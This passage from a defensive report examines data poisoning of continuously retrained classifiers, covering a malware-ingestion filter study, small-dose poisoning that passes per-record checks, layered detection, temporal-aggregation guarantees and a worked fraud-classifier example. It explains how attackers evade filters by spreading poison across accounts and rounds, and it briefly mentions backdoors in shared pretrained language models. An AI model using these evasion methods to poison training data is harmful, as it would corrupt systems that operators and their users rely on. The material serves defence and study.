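An ensemble can also filter records before they enter the training store. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, May 2026) tested such a filter. The attacker in the study can submit files to the feed used to train a malware detector and knows roughly which features the detector uses, but can't see the detector or its private training data. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model on public data and alters malware until the substitute classifies it as harmless. The poisoning succeeds if the pipeline also labels those files harmless and trains on them.

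Without the filter, the effect on the detector was as follows.

| Alteration to the malware | Share of poison | Recall | Harmless files flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.72% | 3.20% | 95.76% | 0.9922 |
| Lightest | 2.85% | 86.03% | 0.92% | 92.56% | 0.9918 |
| Heaviest | 6.73% | 93.12% | 2.00% | 95.56% | 0.9922 |

With the lightest alteration, the detector missed about 140 of every 1,000 malicious files instead of 53. It also flagged fewer harmless files, while its ranking of files, measured by AUC, hardly changed. Much of the harm probably came from a rise in the alarm threshold, from 0.60 to 0.79. An operator might have recovered some of the lost recall by resetting it. A one-point limit on the drop in accuracy would have caught this attack but not the heaviest one. Performance stayed stable when the pipeline labelled the altered malware correctly,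 so the harm came from the false labels.

The filter consists of three models trained on separate data. One examines the distribution of bytes in a file, another examines its text and software libraries, and the third examines its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree. Together they stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean data.

Of every 1,000 poisoning attempts, 44 get through. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts each round and the store keeps every file it accepts, it contains 440 poisoned files after ten rounds. To get 250 files through, the attacker would need about 5,700 attempts. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate that 560,000 new malware samples appear every day, and 5,700 is about 1% of that. The pipeline also rejects 155 of every 1,000 legitimate records. If 1% of submissions are poisoned, a reviewer of the rejected files will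 find about 16 clean ones for each poisoned one.

The structural model provided most of the benefit. It stopped 94.2% of the poison on its own, compared with 25% for the byte model and 18.4% for the text model. On separate test data, the byte model also wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless files, compared with 4.8% for the structural model. An operator might therefore do better with the structural model alone, losing 1.4 percentage points of detection but keeping more clean data, at least against this attack.

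The 95.6% figure applies only to the heaviest alteration, which did much less harm than the lightest. Dolejš and colleagues say the structural model also detects the lightest alteration well. They don't report recall for a detector retrained on the filtered data. Their tests used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, and they leave poisoning over several rounds to future work.

### Records that look ordinary one at a time

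Most of these checks test whether a single record or batch is unusual or harmful. Repeated poisoning can pass every such test and have a significant effect only when the poisoned records or batches are combined.

Suppose genuine readings vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 10, and a filter discards anything more than 30 units from the mean. Each round, an attacker adds ten readings that are 25 units above the mean to 10,000 clean ones. The filter accepts all ten. They raise the batch average by about 0.025, a quarter of its standard error of 0.1, so a drift alarm based on the average can't distinguish the shift from normal variation.

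Combining data from all the rounds helps less here than it did with accuracy. After 25 rounds the store holds 250 poisoned readings, but the average of all 250,000 records is only 1.25 standard errors from a fixed reference. Chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in five, even if the operator knows the true mean exactly and nothing else has changed. To find the poisoned records, the operator needs another feature that they share, such as their source or the same kind of false label.

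Running several simple checks doesn't solve this if they all measure how unusual a record is. A record close to its class average also tends to have close neighbours and a small training error, so it may pass three filters about as easily as one.

### Where simple checks are good value

Simple checks are worth running when the poison is carelessly made, large or badly hidden. In 2020, for example, someone submitted mutated copies of one ransomware file to a virus-sharing platform. Dolejš and colleagues routinely removed near-duplicate files from their dataset with a similarity hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a file changes slightly. A step like this would probably have removed many of those copies before a detector was trained on them.

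The bulk false reports sent to Gmail also showed up as spikes in a chart, which a simple alarm on the number of "not spam" votes could detect. At the Sichuan hospital, a rule flagging susceptible bacteria recorded as having a resistance enzyme would have caught the 287 incorrect entries for review. Neither check requires a second model or much computing power.

Filters sometimes force attackers to use weaker poison, as happened when Zhu and colleagues made their attacker evade the snapshot comparison, but not always. In the malware study, the lightest alteration did the most harm, and *TraceGuard* cites several attacks that became harder to distinguish from clean data without becoming less successful. An attacker who learns that the filter rejects heavily altered files may switch to lighter alterations that do more damage.

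## What would detection in several layers have to cover?

A second check helps only if it uses different evidence from the first. The table below pairs each way a single check fails with a layer that could reveal or limit that failure.

| Layer | Failure it addresses | What the operator examines | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who can write data | Outsiders add records and labels freely | Accounts, permissions, changes to downloaded sources | Less data, more effort for honest users | False records from people with permission to write |
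| Records of origin, including who or what assigned each label | Poisoned records look ordinary one at a time | Sources, accounts or labelling models that suspect records share | Storage, engineering, privacy restrictions | Records from sources that seem unconnected |
| Limits on one contributor's influence, summed over many rounds | Small doses pass a limit that restarts every round | Running totals per account or linked group | Honest heavy contributors lose influence | Poison spread over many unconnected accounts |
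| Tests by group and on chosen sensitive cases | Averages hide damage to rare cases | Error rates in each group | Trusted labels for every group, false alarms | Groups and triggers that nobody thought to test |
| Case-by-case comparison of old and new versions | Improvements elsewhere hide new errors, and correct labels come late | Inputs on which the versions disagree | Running extra models, human review | Faults that all the versions share |
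| Fixed reference and old snapshots outside the pipeline's control | The baseline moves with the attack | Total change since a trusted date | Separate administration, references that go out of date | Poison from before that date |
| Lineage from each released model to its data | Rollback and retraining leave poison in place | Which versions used which records | Keeping old data and old versions | Everything, until another layer raises an alarm |
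| Checks on synthetic data and derived models | Poison passes on through a model's output or weights | Which model wrote each record, and how derived models behave | Retesting every derived model | Traits that leave no visible trace in the data |

### Who can write data, and how much

Access control works best where outsiders have no need to write to the data. NSA's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from May 2025, describes how developers who use web data can accidentally let outsiders change it. Some picture datasets are only lists of links, and when a linked domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. Citing research from 2023, the guidance says that an attacker can often buy control of enough of such a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. To prevent this, the publisher of the list can attach a hash to each picture, which is a short code calculated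 from the file's contents. Developers then discard any download whose hash has changed.

The other weak point is timing. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot and have the edit copied before anyone corrects it. The sheet cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests taking pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. Without such measures, a persistent attacker can try this 24 times a year.

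A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but the record may have been false from the start. The same limit applies to the signed, append-only database of data changes that the NSA recommends. The operator checks the database's certificate before each training run and aborts the run if the check fails, which should expose someone who secretly edits the training store. But a false "not spam" vote cast through the normal button goes into the database with a valid signature.

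To help against repeated poisoning, the database also has to record which person or model version assigned each label, when it arrived, and whether anyone later reversed it. An operator can then find the sources whose labels most often turn out to be wrong. AWS similarly advises operators to record who changed the training data, what they changed and when.

Rejected records belong in the database too. Suppose a filter catches only one poisoned record in five, and an attacker sends five a week. If the filter's misses are independent, it has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of the 20 records sent in the first four weeks. A reviewer can see that several rejected records came from the same source only if the pipeline keeps them.

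Abtahi and colleagues point out that American and European privacy laws may restrict linking records across patients and hospitals, and that investigators often need those links to find a coordinated campaign.

Limits on contributors have to apply to their total contributions over time. A limit of five records per account per week lets a single account add 250 records in 50 weeks, while a lifetime limit of five means an attacker needs 50 accounts to add as many. A strict lifetime limit would also block the most helpful honest users, so an operator might instead give each further label from the same person less weight. Either way, the operator should combine the contributions of accounts that share a device, a payment card or some other link.

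For pages collected from the web, the NSA sheet suggests a related rule of trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker then has to poison many sites instead of one. This is less of an obstacle to an organisation that already runs many sites, as the Pravda network does.

### Testing the groups that an average hides

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes attacks on whole subpopulations in AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. A subpopulation is a group of cases with similar features, such as the fake invoices in the spam example. The number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of the group, so attacks on the smallest groups need the fewest. These groups are also the hardest to test.

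Testing every possible group would produce too many false alarms. A dataset with 20 yes-or-no features has 760 groups defined by a pair of features, so if each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an operator can expect about eight every round. It makes more sense to choose a few dozen groups where an attacker would profit or an error would do serious harm, and to obtain trusted labels for those.

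NIST also cites an impossibility result for defending against subpopulation attacks, and research that found backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack. So no choice of groups will cover every attack.

### Comparing versions case by case

Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many inputs. Suppose a new spam filter corrects 100 of the old filter's mistakes in 10,000 messages and makes 100 new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the two filters disagree on 200 messages. If fake invoices make up 0.5% of the mail and the disagreements are spread evenly, about one of the 200 would be a fake invoice. If reviewers find 30 instead, they have reason to investigate, even though nobody set up a test for fake invoices.

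This comparison doesn't need correct labels in advance. The operator can run it on live inputs and ask people to check only the disagreements, which helps when correct labels take months to arrive. It may also expose a backdoor, because live traffic contains the trigger as soon as the attacker uses it, and a version of the model from before the poisoning will probably give a different answer. A reviewer may still mistake that disagreement for an ordinary error.

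Abtahi and colleagues propose that radiologists review cases on which the current version of the model disagrees with either of the previous two, looking for shifts that affect particular groups of patients. If the poison takes effect slowly, all three versions will soon share most of the fault and agree on the wrong answer. An operator who retrains weekly could instead keep versions from one, four, 16 and 52 weeks ago. Drift will make the oldest version disagree with the current one more often, giving reviewers more cases to check, but the oldest is also the most likely to predate the attack.

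Abtahi and colleagues also suggest comparing models from different suppliers. This should expose poison that reached only one supplier's model, but it may miss poison in web pages that both suppliers used for training.

### References, lineage and derived models

The old versions and test sets need protection from whoever can change the pipeline. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work by IBM's X-Force security team on commercial machine-learning platforms, including those of Microsoft and Google. An intruder with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on these platforms. If the same credentials give access to the reference models, the intruder can replace those too. Keeping the reference models and test sets in a separate account, which the pipeline can read from but not write to, avoids this. It also gives running totals, such as the cumulative-sum rule, a baseline that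 retraining can't change.

Lineage determines how much an operator can do after an alarm, although it doesn't detect anything itself. NIST describes tracing a wrong answer back to its training records, which depends on lineage, as another layer of defence once someone has noticed an attack.

The same records should cover models and data that come from other models. An operator that withdraws a poisoned version can then trace which labels that version generated and which smaller models were trained from it. NSA advises customers who buy models to ask for formal certification that the supplier's systems are free of known compromised data. This certification is useful after a public incident, but a supplier can honestly certify a model that contains undiscovered poison. Customers therefore have to run their own group tests on the finished model and repeat them after any fine-tuning.

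### Why the layers do not simply multiply

If three checks each miss 20% of poisoned records and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of those records get past all three ($0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$). If all three miss the same records, 20% get through, the same as with one check.

Real checks usually fall between these extremes, because some records are hard for any check to recognise. Suppose 10% of the poison is so well hidden that every check misses it, while each check independently misses one in nine of the remaining records:

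| | Easier 90% of the poison | Well-hidden 10% | All poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by any one check | 11% | 100% | 20% |
| Missed by all three | 0.1% | 100% | 10.1% |

Each check still misses 20% overall, but the three together miss about 10%, or 13 times as much as the simple multiplication gives. The well-hidden share can also grow, because an attacker who works out what those records have in common will send only that kind, and then everything gets through. NIST notes that in federated learning, motivated attackers can get around filters on participants' updates by building the filter's conditions into their own calculations.

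The malware filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested is a rare case where the product of the miss rates can be compared with a measurement. Its three models missed 5.8%, 75% and 81.6% of the poisoned files on their own. If those misses had been independent, the filter would have let 3.5% through; it actually let through 4.4%. The difference is small, probably because the models examined different parts of a file, but the test covered only one kind of alteration on one dataset.

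Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the poison. A group test and a label audit both fail if they rely on the same false labels, and one stolen password may give an attacker access to the training store, the database of data origins and the saved models. An operator can measure some of this dependence by sending several kinds of deliberately bad records through the checks and counting how many pass every check, then removing all the bad records before training. This test covers only the kinds of poison that the testers thought of.

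False alarms accumulate as well. If eight layers each raise a false alarm in 2% of weeks, independently, an operator who retrains weekly will get false alarms in about eight weeks of the year. Staff who have investigated several of them may start to approve releases without checking them, or loosen every limit until the alarms stop.

### Defences with proofs

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, but each guarantee assumes a limit on what the attacker can do. For the voting ensembles in the last section, the limit was the number of poisoned records, which a patient attacker eventually exceeds.

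Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use time as the limit instead. They give every record a birth date, the time when it became available for collection, and describe an attack by two numbers:

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1 \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the birth dates of the first and last poisoned records, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when data collection ends. If collection ends in December and an attacker was active from March to May, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three. A model is temporally robust on a given input if no attack within a set limit on earliness or duration can change its prediction, however many records the attacker adds or removes.

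Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period on data from the last $n$ periods only. The latest $k$ models then vote on every input. An attack that began $\tau$ periods ago can have influenced only the last $\tau$ models, so the proof assumes the worst and gives all of those votes to the attacker. Let $V_y$ be the number of votes for the winning answer among the older models, and $V_{y'}$ the number for some other answer. The winner is safe if, for every other answer,

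$$V_y \ge V_{y'} + \tau$$

with one extra vote required if a tie would go to the other answer. When 24 monthly models all agree, the guarantee covers attacks that began up to 11 or 12 months ago, depending on how ties fall. Answers with a narrower majority get less protection.

Duration is a harder test, because a short attack may have happened at any point in the history. If each model trains on $n$ periods of data, an attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can influence $\tau + n - 1$ models in a row. A unanimous vote of 24 models can withstand about 12 months of poisoning if each model trains on a single month. If each trains on 12 months, every poisoned month affects 12 models, and the guarantee covers one month at most.

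Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between 2012 and 2017. The models sorted each headline into one of 41 categories, using only data from earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, the best result among the training periods they compared. Accuracy fell only slightly when 24 models, each trained on one month, voted instead. The vote was provably safe for what they call "a sizable share" of the test headlines, relative to the single model's accuracy. This protection covered attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

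Voting adds little training to a pipeline that already trains a new model every period, because it reuses the older models. Running 24 models on each input adds more computation, although the models can share most of it. Drift is a larger problem. Training on 12 months of headlines instead of one month cut accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. Fraud and spam probably behave more like world news, in which case a vote that includes two-year-old models would be unreliable on recent scams.

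The guarantee also requires several things of the pipeline:

- The attacker can't set birth dates. If someone buys an expired domain and replaces an old picture, the publication date on the list is misleading, so the operator should use the date of its own download.
- Each model's training must depend only on its own periods. Fine-tuning last month's model would carry old poison into the new one, and so would letting last month's model label this month's data.
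- Any component that the models share must be clean. All the headline models used the same pretrained language model to process the text, and a backdoor in that could affect every vote.

Even if the pipeline meets these conditions, the guarantee is weakest against the slowest attacker. A month with a single poisoned record counts as fully corrupted, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds one poisoned record a month for 13 months, even though that attacker would probably fail in practice.

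An investigator can also use the theorem, because it applies whether or not the stored data are already poisoned. For any disputed decision, the investigator can use the votes to calculate the time by which an attack must have started to have changed the outcome.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* offers the guarantee that comes closest to covering repeated poisoning, because it allows the attack to continue indefinitely. The attacker sees and reacts to every update, but each incoming record has only a fixed probability of being poisoned, and poisoned records must stay within a set range. Suppose a system keeps a running estimate of an average, 2% of the readings are poisoned, and the system rejects any reading more than 30 units from the true mean. In the long run, the attacker can shift the estimate by at most $0.02 \times 30 = 0.6$ units on average. The range has to stay fixed, whereas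 the anomaly detector widened its own limit every week.

For linear classifiers, the paper calculates a similar upper bound on the long-run average loss, a measure of error. The researchers tried three attacks on simple image tasks, poisoning 1% to 5% of the data, and the measured loss stayed below the bound every time. They also applied the method to a small reward model, which scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are. But they leave deep networks to future work, and the proof assumes the clean data don't drift.

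These guarantees all limit something different:

| Guarantee | What the attacker may do without limit | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on separate parts of the data | Continue for years | Too many poisoned records in total |
| Wang and Feizi | Add any number of records | Starting too early or continuing too long |
| *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* | Continue forever and adapt to every update | Controlling too large a share of incoming data |
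| Hu and Duan | Make very large changes in a poisoned round | Poisoning a constant share of all rounds |

A slow, persistent attacker will eventually break every guarantee in the table except the third, which so far applies only to simple models in settings without drift.

### A fraud classifier retrained every week

Suppose a payment company retrains its fraud classifier every week on 50,000 newly labelled payments. About 500 of them are gift-card purchases, of which 50 are fraudulent. When the classifier's score for a payment is inconclusive, the company asks the customer to confirm the payment in its app and labels it "legitimate" if the customer says yes. An attacker who controls 40 accounts uses this to get ten fraudulent gift-card purchases a week labelled as legitimate. The real card owners dispute those payments about eight weeks later.

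The classifier initially misses 10% of gift-card fraud. Suppose the poison raises this rate by one percentage point a week. The change in accuracy will be too small to notice, because only one payment in 1,000 is a gift-card fraud. The next table shows when other layers could detect the increase.

| Layer | First likely warning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running total per linked group, with a limit of 15 confirmations in 13 weeks | Week 2, if the accounts share a device | The group has made 20 confirmations |
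| Staff contact the card owners for 50 random gift-card payments a week | About week 5 | They have found seven or eight false labels instead of two or three |
| Test on 200 old gift-card frauds, with a limit of ten more misses than the original version | Week 6 | The new version misses 12 more |
| Comparison with a version from before the attack on live gift-card payments | About week 8 | In four weeks, the new version approved 33 payments that the old one would have blocked, instead of 20 |
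| Count of reversed labels by source | From week 9 | Disputes over the first week's payments arrive |
| Running total per single account | Never | Each account confirms one payment every four weeks |
| Test on the same 200 frauds, compared with last week's version | Never | Each version misses only two more than the last |
| Signed database of data changes | Never | The false labels arrive by the normal route |

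The figures are based on the assumptions that 1% of honest labels are wrong and that, without an attack, the new version would approve five gift-card payments a week that the old one would block. Chance alone would then produce seven or more false labels in about one in 70 five-week periods.

If the attacker has kept the accounts unconnected, the company has a suspicion in week 5 and a second warning in week 6. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, because one comes from rechecked labels and the other from the model's behaviour on old cases that the attacker can't reach.

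The company should then hold back the new version, pause automatic retraining, and leave the reference score unchanged until someone finds the cause. Stopping the release is not enough, because the version in service already has most of the fault. Staff can review each gift-card payment on which the version in service and the pre-attack version disagree, which should be only a few a day.

Records of origin let the company start its search for the 60 poisoned payments with gift-card purchases that customers confirmed in the app. There are at most 3,000 of these, whereas without the records it would have to examine 300,000 payments from six weeks. After correcting the labels, it can retrain from a clean version and repeat the test on the 200 old frauds. It should also check some labels from before week 1, in case the attack began earlier.

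The company also has to keep poisoned labels out of the training data. It could wait until the usual dispute period has passed before accepting a customer's confirmation as a label. That would keep out most of this poison, but the classifier would learn about new patterns of legitimate spending eight weeks late.

Temporal aggregation wouldn't warn anyone in this example, but it could give the other layers more time to detect the attack. With 24 weekly models, only six have been trained on poisoned data by week 6. If the other 18 all classify a payment as fraud, the attacker can't change the result. This protection lasts about 12 weeks, and several other layers should have raised an alarm by then. But each model would learn from a single week's data, with only about 50 examples of gift-card fraud, and might miss more fraud than the current classifier even without an attack.

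The example is also an easy case for the defender, because the company happened to test gift cards separately. If the attacker had chosen a group it didn't test that way, the company would have to rely on random checks of all its labels. Rechecking 200 of the 50,000 payments each week would find one of the ten poisoned records only about once in 25 weeks.

### What official guidance leaves out

NIST agrees that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning, and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It also says that the attackers in the Tay, Gmail and ransomware cases were "counting on the fact that models are continuously updated". But the defences in its chapter on poisoning, which include cleaning the data, making the training more robust and inspecting the result, mostly concern one training set or one finished model. None of them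 measures how much a model has changed over many updates, or how much one contributor has added in total.

The NSA sheet recommends that operators clean the data before every training run and validate the model whenever new data or user feedback enters it. This is good advice, but an operator who follows it exactly can still approve a loss of 0.3 points every week, because the sheet doesn't recommend comparing each model with a fixed reference. Its rule that slow change probably means drift makes the problem worse. The sheet also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but later results from Souly and colleagues undercut this advice for simple backdoors.

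The sheet matters because of its audience. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Many of them run systems in which a fault that develops slowly could do damage for a long time.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, and *Towards Secure MLOps* maps them to the stages of a pipeline, which helps operators find unprotected entry points. But a catalogue organised by technique puts a single poisoned batch under the same heading as small amounts of poisoned data added over a year, although the two call for different monitoring. *Towards Secure MLOps* makes the related criticism that most earlier surveys treat each stage as independent, even though early decisions affect the risks at later stages.

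Of the guidance discussed here, AWS's comes closest to a comparison over time. AWS advises operators to test new models against previous versions on consistent datasets and to look for losses in specific areas. But it doesn't specify how far back to compare, and an operator who always compared each new model with the one just before it would repeat the mistake of the moving baseline.

### Has anyone tested a complete layered system?

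Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete layered defence against poisoning over many rounds of retraining. AWS describes its recommendations as "multiple layers of protection" but reports no measurements of how well they work together. Abtahi and colleagues propose the most detailed combination, which includes version comparisons, models from several suppliers and human review. They label every configuration theoretical and unvalidated, and they have not assessed the computing costs or whether hospital staff would have time for the reviews.

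Existing experiments cover only parts of such a system. Dolejš and colleagues measured three filters together, but only for one round of poisoning. Wang and Feizi simulated 35 months of updates, but assumed that the data were clean and calculated what an attack could have done. Neither result shows how much poison gets past all the layers when the attacker knows about them and has months to adjust, which is the figure that matters most to an operator of a layered defence.
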